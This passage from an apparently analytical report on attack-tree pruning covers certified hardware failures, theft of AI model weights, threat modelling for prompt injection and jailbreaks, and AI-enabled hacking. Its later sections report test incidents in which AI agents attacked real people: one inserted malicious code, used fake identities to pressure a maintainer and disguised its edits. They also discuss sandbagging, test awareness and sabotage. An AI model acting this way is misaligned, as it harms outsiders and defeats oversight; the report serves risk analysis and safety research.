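| A follower in a repair workshop | 15 | medium |
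| A follower without permission to touch the car | 21 | low |

For major impact, the risk value ranges from 1 to 4. The differences are reasonable because these attackers have different means, but they become a problem when two analysts assume different attackers and don't write down which. Breier and Hou chose the values themselves, so the table shows how large a disagreement could be, but they did not measure how often independent teams disagree.

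### Certified products that failed

In 2017, researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues showed that certified chips from Infineon had been generating weak cryptographic keys for years. An attacker could calculate a card's secret key from its public key without touching the card. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on roughly 750,000 identity cards.

In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab extracted a secret key from a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to computers. He needed only a few minutes of electromagnetic measurements from its Infineon chip, followed by analysis. The flaw he exploited had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest level.

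In both cases the evaluators apparently missed the flaw, so better scoring would not have helped. An attack tree with a missing branch has the same problem. The 80 evaluations all concerned one manufacturer's software, so they were not independent failures, and two cases can't show how often certified products fail. But the cases show that professionals can miss the same flaw in repeated evaluations.

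Experts may have overestimated the difficulty of one attack on car parts without such certificates. In 2009, Ruddle and colleagues gave 35 points to illegally acquiring, modifying or breaking a vehicle's keys. In 2016, researchers used standard programming tools to read the master keys for one manufacturer group's remote door locks out of the cars' electronics. They could then clone a remote control from a single intercepted signal. Under Breier and Hou's values, this kind of read-out gets 4 points for the first attacker and 3 for a follower. The comparison isn't exact, since the EVITA rating was for cars in general and covered other keys too, but a gap of 31 points is hard to explain by that alone.

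### How the ratings change

The Common Criteria describe the point values as "not mathematically proven" and allow authorities to adjust them for particular technologies. According to the standard, the points can't account for every circumstance but should give a better indication of resistance than evaluators would have without them.

For smart cards, a group of manufacturers, laboratories and certification bodies maintains the rating points and a catalogue of known attacks that evaluators must consider. ENISA says the equipment categories need revising as computing power grows and tools become cheaper. According to the Common Criteria (2013), the smart-card rules went through at least five versions between 2007 and 2013, with the rating categories updated in 2009. The European version of February 2025 still needed the Commission's approval to become binding when ENISA published it.

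An attack's score can also fall without a new table. Once the certification bodies consider a technique mature, evaluators stop awarding points for the time and expertise needed to invent it. In the 35-day version of the bank-card attack, developing the attack earns 5 points for time and 5 for expertise. If all ten were for inventing the technique, the total would fall from 25 to 15, too low for any rating. The card would be unchanged, but attacking it would be easier.

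These revisions affect the next evaluation. They can't repair a card a bank has already issued, and they depend on somebody publishing or reporting the attack.

Breier and Hou suggest a stricter rule for cars. Until there is evidence that a part resists a physical attack, the analyst should assume that the attacker is a follower who already has instructions. In their example, the attacker tries to extract a key from a security chip by measuring its power consumption. The attack scores 8 points, with a risk value of 5, unless the supplier provides a suitable test report, which raises the score to 27 and lowers the risk value to 2. A description of the chip's defences isn't enough, because it doesn't show how well they work. An analyst pruning an attack tree should therefore not discard an attack merely because the product contains a countermeasure.

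### One level for every buyer

A certificate sets the same level of resistance for everyone who buys the product, whereas pruning starts from one attacker's limits. The points total also doesn't show which resource the attacker needs. An amateur who spends seven months preparing an attack with public information and ordinary equipment, and needs brief access to the product, scores 19 points for time and 1 for opportunity, or 20 in total. An expert with bespoke equipment and sensitive inside information might need only a day and unlimited access, and would also score 20, with 6 points for expertise, 7 for equipment and 7 for information.

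Both attacks score 20, so a product vulnerable to either one can still pass level 4. The first should concern a buyer who worries about patient amateurs, and the second should concern a buyer with a well-equipped competitor and a disloyal supplier. An attacker profile with separate limits for time, skill and equipment would distinguish the two attacks.

The Common Criteria allow the author of a product's security requirements to describe the expected attackers factor by factor, for example as experts with specialised equipment. But the author makes this choice for the product, and a particular buyer may face different attackers. A fixed level suits a manufacturer that sells millions of identical cards and can't know who will attack each one. A buyer who does know can find useful information in the laboratory's technical report, where evaluators have to record the points for each factor for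 every remaining vulnerability they found.

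## Human attackers against AI systems

To steal an advanced AI model, an attacker needs a copy of its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. In 2024, the reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would have cost less than half a cent for about 750 words.

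### Five classes of thief

These figures come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND of how someone might steal a model's weights. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, mostly from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 kinds of attack, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and defined five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (OC for "operational capacity").

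The experts helped rate every attack for every class. A rating of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points. The last column of the table gives the number of attacks with a rating above 1.

| Class | People and time | Budget | Attacks rated above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | one person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | 10 of 38 |
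| OC2, professional opportunists | one capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | 15 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | 29 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | 37 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | 38 |

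OC4 lacks only one attack, a military takeover of the building. Bribery rates 1 for the two weakest classes and 4 for crime syndicates.

RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class of attackers with the same number. RAND normally introduces a defence against an attack at the lowest level whose attackers have a rating above 1 for that attack. For example, eavesdropping on the signals that leak from computer hardware has a rating of 1 for the first three classes, so protection against it starts at SL4. In RAND's ratings, nine attacks are out of reach for these three classes but not for states, although the text gives the number as eight.

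SL1 includes basic measures such as multi-factor login. SL3 adds a programme against disloyal employees and requires two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers. SL5 requires eight and keeps stored weights on a completely isolated network. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve.

This is pruning with a cut-off at a 20% chance of success instead of a budget. Each rating is for a single operation so, as RAND points out, an attack below the cut-off can still be a threat if many groups try it.

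Each rating also applies to only one attack, whereas a theft usually needs several in a row. RAND notes that the ratings don't cover attackers' ability to "creatively string these attack vectors together", so an analyst who wants to rule out whole scenarios still has to draw an attack tree.

Experts agreed more about weak attackers than about states. Some thought SL3 was enough against everybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Prices are a poor guide to what states can do. A browser flaw might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but a state that already has one can reuse it for much less. A defender who compares the full price with the budget for one operation may therefore rule out an attack the state is ready to carry out.

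### From weights to ideas

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, wants those companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft of the requirements. It adopts RAND's strongest class of attacker but covers more than the model's weights, including research, the data that goes into a model, which an attacker could poison, and the model's outputs, which a competitor could use to train an imitation. Security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, but this doesn't commit either company to following it.

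The draft sets a physical limit on how fast data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights. This deals unusually well with branches missing from the attack tree, because every theft over the network has to send the weights out, even if it uses a method nobody has thought of. RAND expected the weights of the largest models to take up terabytes, and at a hypothetical limit of 100 kilobytes per second, a single terabyte would take 116 days to leave. The limit does nothing against someone who carries out a disk, and the draft permits encrypted disks for larger transfers.

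The limit doesn't protect ideas either, because an employee can explain a new training technique in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to such techniques, keeping the five classes of attacker and listing 44 attacks. Six are new, including reading an employee's screen over their shoulder and learning secrets from former employees. The researchers warn that the list is not exhaustive.

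Some of the new ratings differ sharply from the old ones. In 2024, tampering with outside software that an AI company builds into its own had a rating of 1 for amateurs. Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reported high ratings for attacks through outside software at every attacker level, including amateurs. The two reports concern different assets and draw on different experts, so the difference doesn't prove that the attack became easier. But an analyst who copied the 2024 rating would have pruned an attack that the later experts considered open to almost anyone.

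### STRIDE for systems that learn

RAND's 2024 list covers only theft, so it leaves out poisoned training data and most prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Several adaptations of STRIDE try to cover these attacks.

*STRIDE-AI* (2026) keeps the six types of threat but extends their meaning. Tampering now includes contaminating the training data so that the model learns something false. Elevation of privilege becomes jailbreaking, or getting a model to do what its developer has forbidden. The analyst follows the data from collection to the model's answers, looks for the six types at each boundary, draws attack trees and chooses defences by risk score. Software then tests the system with manipulated inputs and known jailbreaks.

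*AegisShield* (2025) describes an earlier method, by Mauri and Damiani (2022), that has the same name as this version and also adapts STRIDE to machine learning. *ASTRIDE* (2025) presents a tool for AI agents, which are models that operate other programs. Agents add the threat of unsafe tool use. If an agent can read and send e-mail, a message with hidden instructions might make it forward confidential documents to the attacker.

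These methods give the analyst better categories but little information about who could carry out a threat. *STRIDE-AI* treats risk scores above 20 as critical. *Graph of Effort* (2025) describes a version for language models that adds ratings for damage, reproducibility and exploitability, three of the five scales in Microsoft's DREAD. Like the original DREAD scores, these ratings rank threats but don't show which ones a given attacker could carry out.

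An outsider might tamper with a model's training data by publishing false text on a website that the developer later collects, and an employee might do so by altering the training files directly. Altering the files requires access to the developer's network, so the analyst can exclude that attack for an outsider without access, but has to keep the website attack.

Values for attacks on a model are also harder to measure than the price of cutting gear, because the same attack may fail many times before it works. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt costs one cent. The attacker can expect to spend $10, which almost anyone can afford. But a tester who tries it 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no success, and may wrongly mark the leaf as impossible.

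### Keeping an attack beyond a novice's skill

A developer whose weights are safe still has to consider what customers might do with the model. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The simplest kind is an inability argument, in which the developer tries to show that the model can't cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the usual premises:

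- The developer has identified the ways in which the model could cause such harm.
- Testers have designed proxy tasks, which are simpler tests that a model would have to pass if it could do the harmful thing.
- The model fails these tasks even after extra training on them.
- The extra training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
- The model will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.

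*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to hacking. Each of its risk models combines an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the main example, a "technical non-expert" wants to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure such as a power grid. The developer has to show that this person, with the model's help, can't perform as well as the next class up, a "cybersecurity apprentice". The proxy tasks are hacking exercises in which the player must find hidden text.

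This is pruning by skill. In an invented example on Ingoldsby's scale of 1 to 100, the non-expert might have a skill of 15 and the attack might require 35. If the model raises the non-expert's skill to 25, the attack stays out of reach and the developer can release the model. If a later model raises it to 40, the attack is within reach and can no longer be pruned. The later model changes the attacker profile but leaves the tree and its leaf values the same.

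Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the easiest harmful attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for a model. A model may be good at reading a million lines of code, which people find hard, yet bad at a step they find simple.

Goemans and colleagues add a category of "novel" attacks for everything that doesn't resemble a known one. Like Schneier's "unknown attack" leaf, this category makes the list complete by giving a name to what the analyst doesn't know. Since nobody can test for these attacks in advance, the developer promises to watch for them and to take the model offline if necessary. They admit that the harm might come before the developer can respond and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw its product. If the developer has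 published the weights, it can't withdraw them.

The measurements are uncertain too. The testers need to know how well real novices and apprentices do on the same tasks, but volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals. A company that wants to release its model may choose tasks the model fails. A foreign state with better training data than the testers may get more out of the model. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the pass mark cautiously to allow for such gains, much as an analyst might keep attacks that cost somewhat more than the attacker has. The model might also underperform on purpose, in which case the adversary is the AI system itself.

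The last premise, that the model will remain unable to do the tasks, can fail even if nobody changes the weights. Goemans and colleagues note that better prompts, additional tools and surrounding software can dramatically improve a model's results. An argument that was sound at release may therefore need new tests a few months later. For the strongest models, developers may no longer be able to argue that the model is incapable of hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened test network for a median cost of $168, so its developer has to make a different argument, based on safeguards.

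An inability argument about skill can also succeed while harm increases. Suppose a professional who could attack one company a month can attack ten with the model's help. The model hasn't enabled anyone to carry out a kind of attack they couldn't before, so no pruned branch goes back into the tree. Goemans and colleagues leave such increases in the number of attacks to future research.

### Estimating the help at each step

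In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate the yearly damage from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. They estimate all four first without AI, and then for attackers who use it.

Small changes multiply in such a model. In an invented example, 100 attackers each make five attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 120 attackers, eight attempts, 3% and $1.1 million, the total becomes $31.7 million. A developer who looked only at the chance of success would see a 50% increase, although the damage had more than tripled.

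To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divide an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access or stealing passwords. The attacker has to succeed at every tactic in the model. They considered attack trees but decided against them because a tree for one typical network would not represent all the others, there is little data about specific networks, and experts would have had to estimate too many values. Some tactics still have small trees beneath them, with OR nodes, where the attacker can try every alternative, and "choice" nodes, where the attacker can try only one. The same distinction separated the fault tree from the attack tree in Budde and colleagues' comparison.

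The nine scenarios use RAND's classes and range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a state. For one scenario, nine security experts estimated each factor. They imagined attackers with a model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty, and they revised their estimates after a discussion. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had applied a similar method to one step of a six-step attack. To cover all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues had language models play the experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers.

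In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with 2025 AI than without AI. Attackers gained most in the tactics of getting into a network, running malicious code there and doing the final damage. Weak attackers did not consistently gain more than strong ones. The estimates were even higher for a model that could solve every benchmark task, which is probably closer to the models of late 2026.

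The human experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. They also differed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable models. The language models predicted less damage than the humans did and were more confident, but nobody has compared either group's estimates with actual attacks. Murray and colleagues published the exact figures so that other experts could say which ones they dispute, and advise against using them for decisions.

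The choice of scenarios may matter more than any of these numbers. Before estimating what AI adds, Murray and colleagues removed combinations of attacker and target that seemed unrealistic, such as an amateur attacking critical infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues had chosen almost the same scenario for their safety case. Enabling an attack that is out of reach without AI is one of the worst things a new model could do, and a study that has already removed the attack can't detect this. Murray and colleagues did test whether AI helps attackers take on larger targets, but only for crime syndicates and states.

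### Seventeen victims in a month

In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations and extort money from them within a month. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the criminal gave the agent a false cover story and some instructions. The agent then scanned thousands of remote-access points, broke into company networks and collected passwords on its own. An analyst who had pruned these attacks from an attack tree because the criminal lacked the skill would have wrongly ruled out all 17.

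One case can't show how common this is. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation.

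The score measures how much an account should worry defenders. The correlation suggests that an attacker's own skill is a poor guide to what they will attempt with a model, but it doesn't prove that skill has stopped mattering, because the score doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed. The type of help attackers asked for was more informative. Only 54 of the 832 used the model to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, and their average score was 56, compared with 47 overall.

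Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% to 56%. Better detection may explain some of the increase, and the data covers only people whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. Even so, a company that set its attacker profiles in the spring and reviewed them a year later would have missed most of this change.

The highest score, 100, went to a group that had spied on governments and critical infrastructure in several countries. It used 30 techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue, but dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. The group differed in using software that let the model carry out a series of steps and select each one without human direction, which ATT&CK has no entry for. An analyst who builds a tree or a risk model from the catalogue can therefore list every technique the group used and still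 miss why it was so dangerous.

RAND's classes can accommodate such changes better than their names suggest because they describe operations rather than people. An amateur whose AI agent does the work of ten professionals is running an OC3 operation, whatever their own skill. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also led the 2024 report, expects AI to give attackers with few resources more and more power. A company that chose SL2 because only lone criminals were interested in it may therefore need SL3 against the same criminals. It can find out by setting the skill limit in its attacker profile to what a person can do with the best model they can get.

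## Failures that come from the AI system itself

An AI agent can do damage inside a company without any human attacker. It may make a mistake, or it may pursue its task by means that nobody approved. Pruning a tree of such failures is safe only under four conditions, which also apply to human attackers:

- The list of scenarios is nearly complete.
- The adversary has limits, and the defender knows roughly what they are.
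- Someone can estimate the leaf values well enough to compare them with those limits.
- The limits and the values stay roughly the same until the next review.

Schneier's example of a burglar breaking into a safe comes close to meeting all of these conditions. There are a limited number of ways into a safe, most burglars have little money, anyone can look up the price of cutting gear, and little of this changes within a year.

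### When nothing is attacking

Suppose an agent pays the wrong salaries because it misread a date. No attacker's budget limits an accident like this, so the analyst needs a fault tree, which uses probabilities instead of costs. Discarding unlikely scenarios is then risky because their probabilities add up. If an analyst drops 1,000 independent scenarios that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year, the chance that at least one of them happens that year is about 10%.

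Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for the worst accident they could imagine. A superintelligence, meaning an AI significantly more intelligent than people in all respects, takes control from humanity and causes a global catastrophe. In the literature of the time, this usually began with a "seed AI" that repeatedly improves itself. The tree has six conditions under an AND node:

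- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
- People build a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to give the AI safe goals.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Preventing any one of these prevents the catastrophe. The tree helps locate disagreements. Someone who trusts containment and someone who expects intelligent machines to become cooperative by themselves may be equally optimistic, but they rely on different branches, and if they are wrong, it would be for different reasons.

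Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they considered many of the values highly uncertain. They were also unsure of some of the gates. One part of the tree has four kinds of safety measure that designers could build into a seed AI, including safe goals and goals that stay stable as the AI improves. If any one measure is enough, the design fails only when all four fail, which is an AND node. If all four are necessary, it fails when any one fails, which is an OR node. Barrett and Baum labelled the gate "AND/OR?". If each measure failed half the time, independently of the others, the design would fail about 6% of the time with an AND node and 94% with an OR node, so better estimates for the leaves would not help much until somebody determines which gate is correct.

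At least six branches are catch-alls with names such as "other failure", which serve the same purpose as Schneier's "unknown attack" leaves. The tree also deliberately excludes any AI that does harm without first becoming superintelligent, so an analyst who used it today would miss every incident described below.

Newer methods deal with uncertain numbers more openly. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) start from the way engineers assess a power grid, which is to diagram its generators, transformers and breakers and combine their known failure rates. A neural network doesn't divide into parts like these, and an AI system may fail in ways that no one has diagrammed. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to estimate in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and to write down the assumptions behind each estimate.

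Broad probability bands get broader at an AND node. If each of three necessary steps has a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the probability of all three is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000.

The numbers come from three sources, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts. Tests of AI models show whether an ability exists, but not how likely it is to lead to harm. Records of past incidents often leave out what the AI contributed. Experts can fill the gaps, but few know both AI and the field in question. If language models stand in for experts, as they did for Murray and colleagues, the estimates come from the same kind of system that is being assessed. Nobody can check these numbers against past AI catastrophes, because none have occurred.

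Most current risk models also treat their parameters as independent, an assumption Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time fail together only 1% of the time if independent, but 10% if the same flaw causes both to fail. A model with ten parameters has 45 pairs to check for dependence.

Other researchers concentrate on making the list more complete. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, starts with a diagram of who controls what. As *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains, the analyst then asks whether each control action could be unsafe because somebody fails to take it, takes it incorrectly or at the wrong time, or continues it for the wrong duration. At the payroll company, one control action is suspending the agent's login. The administrators might fail to suspend it during a leak, suspend it needlessly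 on payday, suspend it an hour too late, or restore it before fixing the problem.

STPA can also find accidents in which nothing breaks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur even when every component in the control loop works properly. Suppose the company adds an outside auditor to its finance mailing list for a week, and the agent is told to send the payroll file to that list. The list is correct and the agent follows its instructions, but an outsider now has the file. An analyst who looks only for broken components would leave this case out of the attack tree. STPA doesn't supply probabilities, though, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* acknowledges that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

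### An agent that is already logged in

An agent that pursues a goal nobody intended is more like an attacker, because it chooses which leaves of the tree to attempt. In the original payroll example, a remote attacker with $400 and skill 4 couldn't carry out any of the four scenarios. Suppose the company gives an AI agent a valid login so it can answer employees' questions about holidays and expenses. The agent isn't supposed to read the payroll file, but reading it would help with some task. It has no money and no physical body, and it scored 6 out of 10 for skill in tests. These numbers are also invented.

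| Scenario | For an outsider | For the agent | Can the agent do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phish a password and defeat the second factor | $500, skill 3 | $0, skill 3, by asking an employee for both in the company's own chat | yes |
| Bribe an employee | $20,000, skill 1 | the same | no, lacks money |
| Obtain a backup and decrypt it | $100, skill 9, physical presence | $0, skill 9, because the login reaches the backup server | no, lacks skill |
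| Buy an unpublished software flaw and use it | $100,000, skill 4 | the same | no, lacks money |
| Find an unpublished software flaw and use it | $0, skill 8 | the same | no, lacks skill |
| Open the file with a permission the login has by mistake | not available | $0, skill 1 | yes |

The agent can carry out two scenarios without spending anything. Giving it $400 would not add a third, but raising its skill from 6 to 9 would add two. Its access matters even more, because the login removes the cost of phishing, makes the burglary unnecessary and provides a route that an outsider doesn't have.

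The company can only guess at a burglar's savings, but it issued the agent's login and can look up what the login opens. Somebody still has to check the actual settings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have been online, but missed a set that also had access and included the fourth incident, from January 2026. It found no others as serious in a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts.

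Fear of prison keeps many people from bribery or burglary, but the company cannot assume it will limit software. A lack of money may also stop limiting the agent if the company later lets it approve payments.

If the company corrects the mistaken permission and stops employees from sharing passwords and codes in chat, the only scenarios left within the agent's budget are decrypting a backup and finding a software flaw. Only the agent's measured skill of 6 rules these out. Many companies would add that a well-trained agent wouldn't try either one. That assumption is also a limit in an attacker profile, like the airlines' assumption that hijackers wanted to live, and an incident in July 2026 tested it.

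### Nineteen actions in four days

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge that the institute gave to seven AI models. The models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. They had access to the real internet so that they could download tools, and the filters that normally block misuse were off. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. The agents took 19 such actions between July 25 and 28.

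Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included such actions.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code, and created several fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI noticed only because the agent had sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the discovery and found no resulting harm.

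AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It explained that such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. In attack-tree terms, AISI had given the agents the skill and access to attack strangers and relied on them being unwilling to. It had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and said it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

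The list of scenarios was also incomplete, because AISI had not anticipated that agents would use their internet access against real people. One agent also left public messages that offered to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. An analyst who sets limits for each run separately would miss this, because one run can leave accounts and tools for the next.

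The circumstances were unusual because the task was to break into something, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude the challenge had no permitted solution. But agents also went beyond what was permitted in runs with correct instructions.

### Right answers and wrong actions

Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real people. During a long task, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They also inserted as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection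 to the exercise. A simulator answered the model's commands, so nothing reached the internet.

With about four of these statements in the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly when asked whether an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued attacking or preparing to attack in 25 of 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

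The explicit prohibition therefore reduced attacks much more than the evidence of harm did, although 3 in 25 is still a high rate for a system that may run thousands of times. The experiment also shows that a company can't find out what an agent will refuse to do by asking it. Six of the seven models compared often attacked under conditions where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This gap between answers and behavior depended partly on how the question was worded, and it was clear in only three models when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

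Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. In 90% of its answers about this, it cited a project file with instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI planted for the exercise, though many human programmers keep such a file. In about a third, it made the circular argument that the exercise must be solvable, so this route must be part of it. All the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training to complete tasks encourages such reasoning, but they had no access to details of the training.

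An agent that refuses to harm real people may still harm someone it wrongly classifies as fictional. Similarly, the payroll company's agent might protect confidential files but mistake one of them for test data.

### Unwilling or merely unable

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also examined the written reasoning to see why the models stopped in the other runs. The Mythos and Opus models are Anthropic's, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.

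| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

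GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but an analyst should treat them differently. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it hit an obstacle, such as a website that blocked it from opening an account. This limit of skill or access may disappear with a better model or an easier target. The later OpenAI models tried in 7% and 32% of runs. The rate was 8% for Opus 4.8 and 60% for the more capable Mythos 5.

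Even the 8% may be too low. Opus 4.8 wrote such long reasoning that 153 of its 200 runs reached the maximum length before the planned end, and it might have gone further with a higher limit.

The low rates for newer Anthropic models are good news only if these models behave the same way outside tests. In just 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test, whereas the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models behave better or recognise the test better. For example, if a model recognises 90% of tests and never attacks in those, a measured attack rate of 1% corresponds to a rate of 10% in situations that it doesn't recognise as tests.

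The 32% figure for GPT-6 Astra could instead be too high, because the model might have been more careful on the real internet. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning correctly described the results of its commands as fabricated. But Mythos 5 had also described its targets as simulated, and the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when a model believes it is in a simulation.

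In earlier tests, described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed case of four models sabotaging safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. In a later round, AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI had warned that a sophisticated model might engage in sabotage only when confident of success, and that its tests might not catch this.

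### A floor where pruning needs a ceiling

Test awareness affects measurements of skill as well as of willingness. A model that completes a task has at least the skill the task requires, but failure is much weaker evidence about its skill, because the model may have lacked time, tools or a good prompt, or may have held back on purpose. Tests therefore give a lower bound on a system's skill, while pruning requires an upper bound. Inability arguments have the same weakness, since they infer from failed tests that a model can't do something.

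In the payroll example, suppose the agent scores 6 because it recognised the test and underperformed, and its real skill is 9. The company has then excluded two scenarios that the agent can carry out, decrypting a backup and finding a software flaw. Adding a safety margin, as an analyst might for an uncertain price, helps only if somebody knows how large the error could be. For a human attacker, the analyst can at least look at what the best people in the world have managed, but there is no such reference group for a new model.

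The agent's skill can also change while it is in use. The company may switch to a newer model or connect new tools without anyone thinking of it as a change of attacker. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires safeguards to match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities "at all times". If the model outgrows them, the system has to detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover.

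A yearly review of the attack tree can't meet that requirement, and AISI's experience shows that even specialists may be late. A company could instead repeat the analysis before every change of model, tools or permissions, but it would still depend on tests to detect the mismatch. Restricting the agent's access is therefore safer than relying on a limit to its skill, because the company can verify only the access restriction.

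Since the incident, AISI has been adding live monitoring and finer controls on network access. It now holds that evaluations should assume that a capable model may try to act beyond its remit, so it no longer counts on the model's unwillingness when profiling the attacker.

### Few assumptions or a long list

Some researchers think that listing failures is the wrong approach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued this in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue that builds on his earlier work on why aligning AI is hard. In his example, an ordinarily careful engineer imagines someone stealing a file of users' passwords, and encrypts the file or guards it better. An engineer with what Yudkowsky calls a security mindset stores only hashes of the passwords, which are enough to check a login, so much less depends on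 keeping the file secret.

Yudkowsky argues that blocking every listed attack still leaves a system open to attacks that nobody thought of. He says designers should instead look for a short argument that the system is secure, with as few assumptions as possible, and examine each assumption closely.

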